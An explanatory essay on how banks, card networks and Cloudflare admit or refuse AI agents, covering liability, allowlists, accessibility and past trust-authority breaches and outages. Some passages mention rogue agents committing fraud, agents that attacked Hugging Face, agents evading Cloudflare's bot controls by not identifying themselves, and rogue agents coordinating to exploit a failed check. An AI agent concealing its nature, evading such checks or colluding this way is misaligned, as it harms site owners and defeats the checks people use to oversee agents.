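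As 中财网 notes, no federal law yet settles how an agent's developer, the business that uses it and the customer should divide a loss. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that AI companies should not be shielded from liability. Bank of America is trying to write rules with agent developers, which may be quicker than waiting for Congress. But an agreement between a bank and a large AI company would not bind the developer of a free agent that a customer runs at home.

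### Letting agents look but not pay

None of the large banks has shut agents out completely. Most offer or plan a view-only connection, which lets an agent read balances and transactions but not move money. Customers have long used this kind of connection for budgeting apps such as Quicken.

These connections usually work through open banking, in which a customer allows her bank to share her data with another company. As with the Personal Agent Protocol, she doesn't have to share her password. Muse already gets balances and investment holdings through Plaid, which provides such links.

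View-only access greatly reduces what a rogue agent can steal directly, but it still exposes a person's salary, rent and debts. A criminal could use those details to write a convincing message that pretends to be from the person's landlord.

Other institutions let agents do more:

| Institution | What an outside agent may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan and Citigroup | Read data through open-banking providers | No logging in with a customer's password |
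| Bank of America | Read balances through approved connections | A human must approve money leaving an account |
| Schwab | Read data and, for some clients, trade | No moving money out |
| Scalable Capital | Analyse investments, set up savings plans and place trades | The user approves each trade, and the agent can't make payments or withdrawals |
| Robinhood | Trade shares and buy things by card without approval each time | Separate funds, spending limits and an off switch |

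Schwab gives AI agents limited access. In the trial described in EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), traders could at first connect only one AI model, and Schwab kept control of the login. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Its customers approve their own trades, so they would presumably bear the loss on a bad one.

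Robinhood, an American brokerage, is the most permissive toward agents. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood puts the risk on the customer. A customer who sets aside $500 for an agent should lose no more than $500 if it makes a mistake, which is much easier to accept than risking her savings. Robinhood can be permissive because it has limited the losses and passed most of them on to customers.

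### The card networks

Visa and Mastercard have been encouraging agents to use their networks. Visa approves the agents that use its protocol, and Mastercard announced a similar programme, Agent Pay, in 2025. Mastercard registers participating agents and gives them digital tokens to use instead of card numbers. A token can be tied to one agent, so cancelling it doesn't cancel the customer's card. The customer's bank can also see that an agent made the purchase.

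Payment networks have more to gain from agents than banks do. They collect a fee on each payment, while the losses from fraud mostly fall on the bank that issued the card or the shop that accepted it. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and the networks' own rules usually reduce it to zero. A shop often has to return the money when a customer disputes an online purchase. These rules work well for stolen cards, but an agent that buys the wrong washing machine has permission to use the card. The shop and the customer could each reasonably claim that the other should pay.

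Card networks could still act against an operator whose agents caused too many disputes. They already track merchants' dispute rates and fine the banks that serve those with the highest rates, and they used the same power against banks that served spammers. The action would be aimed at one operator, but a bank facing such fines might avoid agents in general.

### Would refused agents turn to cryptocurrency?

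Some agents already use cryptocurrency because card fees make very small payments impractical, not because banks have refused them. Card fees often include a fixed charge of around 30 cents, which is six times the price of a web page that costs 5 cents to read. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website in stablecoins, which are digital coins designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

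An ordinary customer has little reason to switch to stablecoins. Her salary goes into a bank account, most shops prefer cards, and a stablecoin payment gives her no simple way to get her money back. When the DDoS-for-hire service vDOS could no longer take PayPal, most customers who had paid by ordinary methods did not move to Bitcoin. People whose agents can't reach their bank will probably pay their bills themselves.

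Honest agents are more likely to move to places where the bank can't see them. A customer can run an agent in her own browser, where it looks much like her, and not tell the bank. As with the cash couriers, the activity continues and the bank knows less about it. She could also move some of her money to a firm like Robinhood. That is ordinary competition, and it may push the stricter banks to offer something better.

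Bans on customers' agents would do little to hinder rogue agents that have no bank account, since these would already be using cryptocurrency or stolen payment details. But if many honest agents also moved to cryptocurrency, the rogue ones would be harder to pick out. Most blockchains still keep a public record of every payment, which gives investigators an advantage they lack with cash. Tracing helped freeze part of the money stolen from Binance, but it works less well on thousands of small payments that nobody reports stolen.

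### How good is the comparison with de-risking?

The economics are similar, since checking every agent may cost a bank more than the visits are worth. Banks have again responded by restricting the whole class, and regulators may be encouraging them. Albu reports that officials have privately welcomed the restrictions. This recalls the informal pressure that critics saw in Operation Choke Point, although this time the banks seem to have acted first.

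Refusing agents has so far done much less harm than closing money-transfer firms' accounts. A firm that loses its account may have to close, whereas a customer whose agent is refused keeps her account and can log in herself. For most people this is an inconvenience, but it is more serious for someone who can't use the bank's website without an agent, perhaps because of a disability.

The legal position is also different for agents. Banks dropped money-transfer firms under laws that required banks to know their customers and punished them for failing. The customer behind an agent has already passed those checks, but no rule yet specifies what a bank must find out about the agent itself. Banks are therefore reacting partly to uncertainty. If the law specified what a bank had to check, and who paid when an agent that had passed the checks still went wrong, banks could estimate the cost of admitting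 agents, and some would probably admit them.

Lawmakers could cause de-risking in the full sense if they made banks answerable for every agent their customers use, left the required checks vague and set large fines. A bank would then have to investigate each operator, as it once had to investigate each money-transfer firm. It could spread the cost of vetting OpenAI over millions of customers, but refusing an agent with forty users would cost it less than reviewing the application.

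## Who pays if only large providers' agents are admitted?

People who use small or home-run agents would be hurt first, along with whoever builds those agents. Websites would be hurt too, because they would lose customers and grow more dependent on the few agent companies they still admitted. By late 2026, the web had moved only partway toward this kind of restriction. Some retailers had made deals with particular AI companies, and Cloudflare had begun to offer its customers separate switches for the best-known agents.

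### Why allowlists favour large operators

Like banks, shops can spread the cost of vetting a large operator over many visits. Suppose a shop spends $500 on reading an operator's security documents and agreeing terms. The check costs 1 cent per visit if the operator sends 50,000 visits a year, but $12.50 per visit if it sends 40. The shop in the earlier example gains only $2 from an honest visit.

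A large operator is also easier to hold responsible, because it has a known address and enough money to pay damages. Its agents are more likely to sign their requests, as ChatGPT's agent has done since 2025. Sites also have more to lose by refusing them. A retailer that turns away Muse will hear from annoyed customers, but if it turns away a hobbyist's agent, it loses one customer and may not notice.

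Admitting only large providers' agents doesn't make those agents safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the biggest AI companies. An allowlist of large providers gives a shop a company to seek compensation from when an agent causes harm, which is useful, but harm may occur just as often.

### What Cloudflare controls

A small website will probably use a supplier's allowlist rather than draw up its own. Traffic to more than 20% of web domains passes through Cloudflare's network, where Cloudflare can block a bot before it reaches the site's own server.

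In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content (Tech Times, *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online*, 2026). On 30 September, Cloudflare reported in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites was automated and that agents were the fastest-growing part. These figures include every kind of bot, such as search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is still running. Semafor quoted a Cloudflare executive as saying that more than half of the company's web requests came from agents, which seems to confuse agents with bots in general. Rijo points out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) that Cloudflare's long post of 5 November gave no figure for agents alone.

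Cloudflare also approves bots and agents. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an approved bot must identify itself reliably and not abuse its access. It can prove its identity with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses or a lookup that ties its address to the operator's domain. It must also obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable.

Until July 2026, Cloudflare's bot controls let approved bots in by default. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced a change on 1 July. Approval now only makes a bot eligible, and the site's settings for that type of bot decide whether it gets in. Unapproved bots are still blocked by default. Cloudflare sorts AI traffic into three types, and new sites have started with these settings since 15 September:

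| Type | What the bot does | Default for new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Collects pages to answer questions later | Allowed |
| Agent | Acts for a person, usually in real time | Blocked on pages with ads |
| Training | Collects pages to train a model | Blocked on pages with ads |

Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare would also move existing free customers to the new defaults if they had not changed their settings. An agent looking for a washing machine could therefore be blocked from a review site funded by advertising but still reach a shop's ad-free product page.

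These defaults also apply to large operators' agents. Large operators get their advantage from a feature that Cloudflare announced on 4 November in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, site owners can now set a separate rule for each of the top personal agents. An owner can block agents in general but allow Muse from the same menu. An agent too small to appear there gets the general rule, unless the owner has Cloudflare's enterprise bot service and writes a rule for it.

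Large companies also did well when they objected to a rule, or at least when it hurt them. In July Cloudflare planned to block crawlers that gather pages for both search and AI training, including Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's, from any site that refused training. On 21 August it allowed such crawlers to keep their search access if they let site owners check how they used the data, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* reports. On the day the new default settings took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" label in an arrangement with the same three companies. A smaller search company could perhaps cooperate on similar terms, but it would have had much less influence over them.

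### Getting an open model admitted

Suppose a man doesn't want an AI company to know what he buys, so he runs an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on his own computer. He wants shops to recognise his agent as legitimate. *Bot Operator Contract Surface*, a technical checklist on the personal website wal.sh, covers most of the preparation this requires.

1. He gives the agent a distinctive name and publishes a page that explains who runs it, what it does and how to contact him. This costs him a web address and some of the privacy he wanted.
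2. He sets up Web Bot Auth for the agent. Free software exists for this, so someone who can program a little should manage it.
3. If he can't get signing to work, he could try to prove his network address instead. This will probably fail, because his broadband company owns the address and may change it at any time.
4. He applies to Cloudflare for approval. Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, an older version of the rules, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. His agent might make 50 in a week. The rules from October 2026 no longer list this minimum, but they still describe approval in terms of a "service".
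5. A shop that uses Cloudflare has to allow agents as a class or make an exception for his. It has little reason to make an exception for one customer.
6. If the shop wants 300 clean visits before it trusts a new operator, and he shops there three times a year, he will have to wait a century.

He can pass the technical steps. He is most likely to fail at Cloudflare's review, and if he gets through that, at the shop.

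An open-source agent can gain approval when a company backs it. Lee's *The age of agents* announced the first four "signed agents" that Cloudflare recognised in August 2025. One was Goose, an open-source program from the payments company Block, designed to run locally. But Lee's definition requires an agent's requests to be signed by the infrastructure or remote browser it uses. Block could hardly put its private key into every downloaded copy of Goose, since anyone could extract the key and sign as Goose.

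The man could rent a remote browser from an approved company that signs requests for him. But that company would then handle his browsing, which defeats much of the purpose of running the model at home. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's November post is mainly about agents hosted this way and deals with local ones such as OpenClaw separately.

He could also skip the application and let the agent use his ordinary browser. For now, the easiest way for a home user's agent to get into a shop is to not identify itself as an agent. Assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise appear as ordinary traffic in its view of logins and sign-ups, and six of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free bot controls.

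### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

Critics objected to the approval system soon after signed agents appeared. In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, positiveblue argues that the system is a company's vendor list rather than an internet protocol, and that nobody should need one company's permission to build things for the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* approves of the signatures but objects to the list. According to the article, agents must apply, meet a policy and reach minimum volumes to be listed, and entries are removed if their traffic drops off. The article concedes that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web.

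Cloudflare replies that site owners decide. They can change any of the defaults, and signing is based on an open specification that anyone can use without Cloudflare. In its July post, Cloudflare adds that honest bots should get more access.

The reply is correct for any single site, since Cloudflare doesn't stop owners from admitting a hobbyist's agent. But if an owner has never opened the settings page, Cloudflare chose the settings. The company is also open about its influence. The July post calls the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", and the company's *BotBase for Operators* tells bot operators that approval increasingly determines whether sites can easily let them in.

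Cloudflare also has commercial interests. It runs a marketplace where site owners set a minimum price for access and AI crawlers bid. It also sells a remote browser for agents, so it decides whether to approve its competitors' agents. Two of the first four signed agents came from competitors, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. This is some evidence that Cloudflare has not abused its position, but it would be better if nobody had to rely on its restraint.

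### Who loses access

Someone whose agent is blocked because it comes from a small provider can usually switch to a large company's agent or do the task by hand. That may mean paying a subscription fee or spending a few more minutes on each purchase, which is a minor burden for most people. The burden is greater for people who chose an agent that runs on their own device to keep their medical or financial affairs private, because a hosted agent sends that information to its operator.

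Disabled people may have no acceptable substitute for an agent. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud, but it works badly when a site's buttons have no labels. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, found detectable accessibility errors on 94.8% of a million popular home pages in 2025. An agent can look at the screen and press an unlabelled "buy" button for a customer who can't find it. If the shop refuses the agent, that customer may be unable to buy anything there. Cloudflare's older bot categories include one for accessibility, but it covers tools that scan websites for problems, not agents that act for a disabled person. A shop could admit disabled customers' agents, but those customers would then have to disclose a disability to get ordinary service.

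Archives and researchers visit many pages and bring no sales. Cloudflare's documentation lists the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine stores old versions of web pages, as an example of an approved type of bot, but publishers can still refuse to admit it. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Most of those sites belonged to one newspaper owner, USA Today Co. The New York Times was blocking the archive's crawlers, and The Guardian had limited their access. Publishers worried that AI companies would take their articles from the archive.

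The Internet Archive thus lost access because of what other companies might do with its copies. Publishers already knew who it was, so identification would not have helped. Such losses are also hard to reverse, since a publisher that restores access in 2028 can't give the archive its front page as it looked in 2026. University researchers who want to compare prices or count advertisements are in a similar position, because they need thousands of pages and have nothing to offer in return.

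*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* argues that limits on collecting web data probably fall hardest on smaller and newer AI developers, which can't afford agreements with publishers. Companies that build agents also face a greater risk of refusal when a task involves several sites. Suppose a trip requires an airline, a hotel and a car hire firm, and each independently admits a new company's agent 60% of the time. The agent can book the whole trip only 22% of the time. A large company's agent, which each admits 95% of the time, can book it 86% of the time. A customer who tries both will conclude that the new company's agent is less capable.

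### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Websites that refuse automated visitors can lose human ones too. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually used robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay out. Because the sites did this at different times from mid-2023 onwards, the researchers could compare traffic at newspapers that had just blocked the crawlers with traffic at those that had not yet done so or never did. They ended the main analysis in May 2024, when Google began showing AI summaries in its search results, because the summaries could also have affected traffic.

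Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers had about 7% fewer visits within six weeks than they would otherwise have had. Estimates were similar across two commercial traffic trackers and a panel of American households whose browsing a research company records. The panel matters most because it tracks people, whereas a fall in total traffic might just mean that bots had left. But its estimate was imprecise, with a range from a 14% fall to a 2% rise.

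Zhao and Berman found no sign that newspapers had blocked crawlers because their traffic was already falling. They also gave the blocking newspapers random false dates for the start of blocking, and none of 50 such trials produced as large a fall. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a wider set of 500 news sites, the fall was clear only among the 50 largest. There was no sign of a fall among sites ranked 101 to 500, although traffic estimates for small sites are less reliable.

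The researchers think the most likely explanation is that AI systems mentioned the newspapers less, so fewer readers thought of visiting them. Few people clicked through from AI answers at the time, so lost links probably mattered less.

A shop can't use this study to estimate what it would lose by refusing agents. A crawler collects articles that may bring a reader later, whereas a shopping agent acts for a customer who wants to buy something now. That suggests refusing agents could cost a shop more than refusing crawlers costs a newspaper. But shopping agents, unlike crawlers that only read, can place fraudulent orders, so a shop may also save money by refusing them. The newspapers also relied on robots.txt rather than blocking crawlers. A comparable study of retailers would need shops that started refusing agents at different times, and sales figures as well as visits.

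Admitting agents has costs too. In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026), Cloudflare argues that websites bear nearly all the costs of the 14 problems it lists, including disputed orders and articles that agents read without anyone seeing an advertisement. Galilee, Papper and Galloni add in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that even well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed. A small site that blocks agents may only be trying to keep its hosting bill down.

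### May a retailer keep rivals' agents out?

Amazon and JPMorgan both restrict outside agents while developing tools of their own. They may have security reasons for this, but the restrictions also prevent outside agents from telling the companies' customers about a better deal elsewhere and acting on it.

The argument for letting retailers choose which agents to admit is that they pay for their websites and deal with the fraud. We don't expect Walmart to let Amazon set up a desk in its stores. American competition law largely allows retailers to make this choice. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. An exception from a 1985 case about ski resorts covers some firms that end a profitable arrangement to harm a competitor, but Amazon had never welcomed Perplexity's agent.

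European law gives outsiders a somewhat better chance. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for car screens, work with an app for finding charging stations. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a dominant company built a platform to be open to others, it may be abusing its position by refusing to make the platform work with an outside app. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A shopping agent's operator might argue that a marketplace open to thousands of independent sellers is such a platform. No court had settled whether a marketplace open to sellers must also be considered open to buyers' agents.

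A retailer's security defence would be more convincing if the retailer held its own agent to the same rules. Amazon did not do this with its buying tool.

The argument that owners may exclude whom they like is also weaker when thousands of owners exclude the same visitors through one supplier's default setting. Customers can go elsewhere if one shop blocks their agent, but they can't avoid a fifth of the web. Shops may also come to regret relying on a few companies' agents. If two companies' agents bring in 60% of a shop's orders, those companies can demand a commission, and a shop that has turned away everyone else's agents will find it hard to refuse.

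### Open registration and appeals

The simplest remedy would be open registration. Any operator that controls a web address and signs its requests would get basic access, such as reading pages and placing small orders, without anyone's approval. Rogue agents could register too, so the limits on new operators would have to be low. The man with the open model could then have his agent compare washing machines, but he would have to approve such a large purchase himself at the checkout. That is a fair compromise, and much better for him than having his agent refused.

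Websites could also use more than one list. Cloudflare has proposed a common format for lists of bots and agents, which would let other organisations publish their own and site owners choose among them, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. A library association could vouch for archives, and a disability charity could vouch for agents that help its members. This would work only if the lists were as easy to switch on as Cloudflare's, because few site owners will look for them.

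Operators also need a way to challenge mistakes. When Cloudflare rejects an application, its dashboard doesn't show why, so the applicant has to ask customer support. Cloudflare can also remove an approved service if an attacker gets into its network addresses or if it has an unpatched security flaw. These grounds are sensible, but even a careful operator can sometimes fall short of them. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* suggests why applicants may get little individual attention. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. It requires online platforms to give users reasons when they remove content or suspend accounts, and it lets users take disputes to an independent body. Operators could have similar rights, with a deadline short enough for a small firm to survive the wait.

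Websites would have less need to refuse whole assistants if they could block individual accounts. Cloudflare now lets some customers see which account a recognised assistant is using to log in, and block that account without blocking everyone else who uses the assistant. A small operator with 400 honest customers and one fraudster could then stay in business. So far this works only for logins and sign-ups, and only for assistants that Cloudflare recognises, so the smallest operators don't benefit yet.

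Cloudflare is also forming a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take proposals on agent identity to standards bodies, but had not named its members by 8 November. If they are all large companies, the resulting standard will probably be easiest for large companies to meet, so the coalition should include people who build local agents and people who depend on them. All of these remedies except open registration require somebody to know the operator fairly well. Cloudflare acknowledged in July that its system might not carry trust beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

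## What happens when a trust authority is breached or goes down?

Attackers who breach a trust authority can pose as anyone it vouches for, and the software that relies on it will usually accept them. If the authority stops working, websites must either lock out honest visitors or let everyone in unchecked. No single authority vouches for all AI agents yet, but Visa and Cloudflare already vouch for agents to some websites. Web certificates have depended on trust authorities since the 1990s, so past failures of those authorities give some idea of what to expect.

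### How web certificates work

Encryption stops strangers from reading a customer's connection to her bank's website, but a connection to a thief's website can be encrypted too. The bank therefore has a certificate, a file that contains its web address and public key. A certificate authority signs this file after checking that the applicant controls the address.

Her browser comes with a list of authorities to trust. Each authority has a "root" key that it uses only rarely, to sign certificates for "intermediate" keys. It uses the intermediate keys to sign websites' certificates. The browser follows the signatures from the bank's certificate back to a root on its list. If all the signatures are valid, it opens the page without prompting her.

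The companies that make browsers and operating systems decide which authorities their software trusts. With few exceptions, each trusted authority can vouch for any website. So a bank that chooses its authority carefully can still be at risk from a careless one it has never dealt with.

Agents' signatures depend on certificates too. Under Web Bot Auth, a shop fetches an operator's public key from the operator's website. An attacker who had a false certificate for that website and could intercept the shop's connection could supply their own key and sign requests in the operator's name.

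### DigiNotar's false certificates

A break-in destroyed DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. According to *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's report on its investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and two weeks later reached the servers that issued certificates. Issuing a certificate also required a private key, which was held in a separate device and which staff activated with a smartcard. But some servers had been automatically signing routine lists of cancelled certificates, which they could do only if someone had left the keys active.

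The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, starting on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when a routine test that had been repaired found certificates missing from its records. It revoked these and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. In August, attackers used that certificate to intercept people's connections to Google, which could have exposed their emails and passwords. Fox-IT counted about 298,000 affected network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, since a household or office can share one address.

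The attack came to light on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on Google's own certificates. Chrome showed a warning to a Gmail user in Iran, who asked about it on a support forum. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate the next day, seven weeks after the attacker issued the first false certificates.

The intruder had tampered with the logs, so nobody could be sure of finding every false certificate. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt by 20 September. Its honest customers had to replace their certificates. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the effect on Dutch public services. The tax administration kept some of its DigiNotar certificates in use with extra precautions, which suggests that dropping an authority quickly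 can be hard.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

A sign-in service such as Microsoft's checks a user's password and then issues a token, a digital pass signed with the service's private key. The user's mailbox checks the signature and never sees the password. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge a token for any user.

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began forging sign-in tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group read the US Commerce Secretary's email and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

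Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. But staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and the company stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. *What Happened with This Week's Azure AD Outage* (Mackie, 2021) probably describes the same outage, which disrupted Teams, email and other services for at least two hours. Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys, so the 2016 key stayed usable for two more years. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government mailboxes.

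The State Department noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June. The next day it received alerts from a rule it had built on a detailed access log, which Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence. Microsoft had invalidated the key and the forged passes by 27 June, about six weeks after the intrusion began. It examined 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, but still didn't know which was right when the Board reported in March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

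Microsoft did not suffer DigiNotar's fate. More than a billion customers relied on it, and most could hardly have stopped accepting its sign-ins for even a week. A dominant authority for AI agents would be similarly hard to punish.

### eMudhra's guessable keys

The most serious known failure of this kind in 2026 involved eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority that browsers began trusting in 2018. In October, researchers found they could work out the private keys of eight of its intermediate certificates in under a second (Otto, 2026, *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*).

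The private key in this system is a secret number. Software calculates the public key by adding a standard point on a curve to itself that many times. If the secret is a random number of about 116 digits, nobody can practically work it out from the public key. But one of eMudhra's private keys was the number four, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Anyone who tried one, two, three and four would have found it, and could then have issued a certificate for any website. Six of the eight intermediates served websites, and the other two certified software.

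eMudhra blamed an error in a script and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Chrome, Firefox and Apple blocked the certificates, and on 22 October the company announced it was leaving the website certificate business. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported that eight more of eMudhra's authorities had lost their status and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust. Certificates had been public for about 18 months before anyone discovered the problem.

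### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Attackers who can steal genuine tokens don't need to forge anything. Many businesses put Drift, an AI chat agent run by the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites, and they often connected it to their customer records at Salesforce through OAuth. Salesloft therefore held working tokens that gave access to hundreds of companies' data.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce. Google's security researchers told The Hacker News (2025) they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, so one theft could lead to many others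 (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*).

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not disclose that thieves had already stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 28 August Google found that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a few accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

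Salesforce received valid tokens from a service its customers had approved, so its own software had not failed. A shop would be in the same position if someone stole the tokens a popular shopping agent held for its users. The thief could act as all of those users at once, and the shop would have to cut off the honest agent to stop the theft.

### When Cloudflare's bot checker crashed

A change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC, not an attack, caused Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, according to the company's account (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made a routine query return duplicate entries for a file that Cloudflare's system uses to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that carries customers' traffic crashed while reading it.

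Visitors started to see error pages at about 11:20. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as a good or bad version of the file went out every five minutes. They put back an older file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare didn't say how many people were affected but called the outage its worst since 2019.

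Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore blocked people too. Cloudflare's CAPTCHA replacement, Turnstile, also failed. The control panel's login page used Turnstile, so most customers couldn't log in to change their settings.

Backups can make such failures less common but don't prevent all of them. Microsoft built several layers of backup into its sign-in service, yet a fault in another Microsoft system took the service down for several hours on 29 October 2025, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Microsoft's *Azure status history* records a problem that affected "managed identities", the credentials that Microsoft's cloud gives to programs, for nearly five hours on 2 and 3 February 2026. A person locked out of a service can sometimes phone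 instead, but a program that depends on such a credential usually has no other way in.

### Failing open or failing closed

A system fails open if it lets visitors through when it can't check them, and fails closed if it refuses them. Cloudflare's Access product, which guards companies' internal applications, failed closed, so nobody whose login failed got into an application. Its email filter came closer to failing open. It lost one of its sources of information but kept delivering messages, with less accurate spam detection.

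Whether a shop does better to fail open or closed depends on how many rogue agents arrive during the outage. Suppose the shop in the earlier example, which gains $2 from an honest visit and loses $200 to a rogue one, expects 1,000 honest visits during a three-hour outage. If it fails closed, it gives up $2,000. If it fails open, it still makes $1,000 if five rogue agents arrive and breaks even if ten do. But if 100 rogue agents have been waiting for the checker to fail, it loses $18,000.

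A population of rogue agents, if one existed, could easily wait for a check to fail. Its members could keep trying many websites and tell each other when a check stopped working, much as the agents in OpenAI's test shared what they learned. If thousands of shops relied on one supplier and failed open, letting agents in whenever the check was down, a single outage might expose them all at once. Attackers who knew this would have a reason to cause one. Failing closed, which means refusing agents during an outage, removes that incentive, but it lets anyone who can knock out the checker shut honest agents out of all those shops, and perhaps people too.

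Most businesses would do better to decide separately for each action. A shop could let unchecked agents read product pages but hold their orders until the checker recovers. It could also keep trusting visitors that passed a check earlier that day, though this gives a thief with a stolen session a little more time. Cloudflare's existing Access sessions worked throughout the outage. Similarly, a shop that has stored an operator's public key can keep checking that operator's signatures for a while if the operator's server is down.

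Businesses should make these decisions before an outage. After Cloudflare's outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised, including who had approved their emergency routing changes and whether they had a plan to undo them. A bypass accidentally left in place after the checker recovers would keep letting agents through unchecked.

### One authority or a hundred?

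It might seem safer to have many trust authorities than to depend on one. That is true for outages but not necessarily for breaches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each authority has a 2% chance of a breach in any year and that the breaches are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 authorities has a breach is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. If any of the 100 can vouch for anyone, as on the web, attackers need only the weakest one.

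| | Chance of a breach in a year | Who is exposed to a breach | Who loses service if one authority goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 2% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 100 authorities that can each vouch for anyone | 87% | Everyone | About 1% of operators |
| 100 authorities that can each vouch for 1% of operators | 87% | 1% of operators | 1% of operators |

If each authority is breached about once in 50 years, a single authority and 100 limited ones expose the same number of operators on average. The single authority's breach exposes every operator at once, while the limited ones have about two breaches a year that each expose 1% of operators. The small breaches are easier to recover from because websites can drop the failed authority and its customers can move to another, which is impossible when there is only one.

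Real breaches are correlated. Fox-IT found a signature in DigiNotar's systems that investigators had also seen after the March 2011 breach of Comodo, another certificate company. A successful attacker may try the same methods elsewhere, and authorities may share faulty software. Breaches would then tend to cluster, with more quiet years in between, and customers who left one authority might move to another with the same flaw.

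### How well have the repairs worked?

Revocation, which means cancelling a certificate or key before it expires, is the oldest remedy, but it works unevenly. DigiNotar could revoke only the certificates it knew about. Fox-IT later changed DigiNotar's system to treat every certificate missing from its records as revoked, which was much safer. Browsers can check with an authority whether a certificate is still valid, but many have accepted the certificate if they got no response. An attacker who controls the connection can block the check, and those browsers will then accept a revoked certificate.

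Browser makers now get better results by sending out their own lists of blocked certificates, and they acted against eMudhra within days. But other software needed changes too, as Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* (2026) explains. A device that never receives the update remains exposed. Websites that accept agents' signatures would need a similar way to get quick notice when an operator's key is no longer safe.

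Public logs have probably been the most successful fix to the certificate system. After the DigiNotar breach, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit new certificates to logs that anyone can search. The log returns a signed receipt, and the main browsers reject certificates without receipts. The logs are designed so that outsiders can detect if an operator removes an entry. In 2015 Google learned from the logs that Symantec, then a leading authority, had issued a google.com certificate that Google had not requested. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

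People can find a false certificate in a log only after it has been issued, and only if they look. eMudhra's flaw sat in public view for 18 months. Much software other than browsers doesn't check for the receipts, including common tools that an agent might use to fetch pages. Sign-in tokens have no equivalent public log, because publishing them would reveal what people were doing. The Cyber Safety Review Board instead recommended that cloud companies give customers detailed access logs at no extra charge, so that more of them could detect intrusions as the State Department did.

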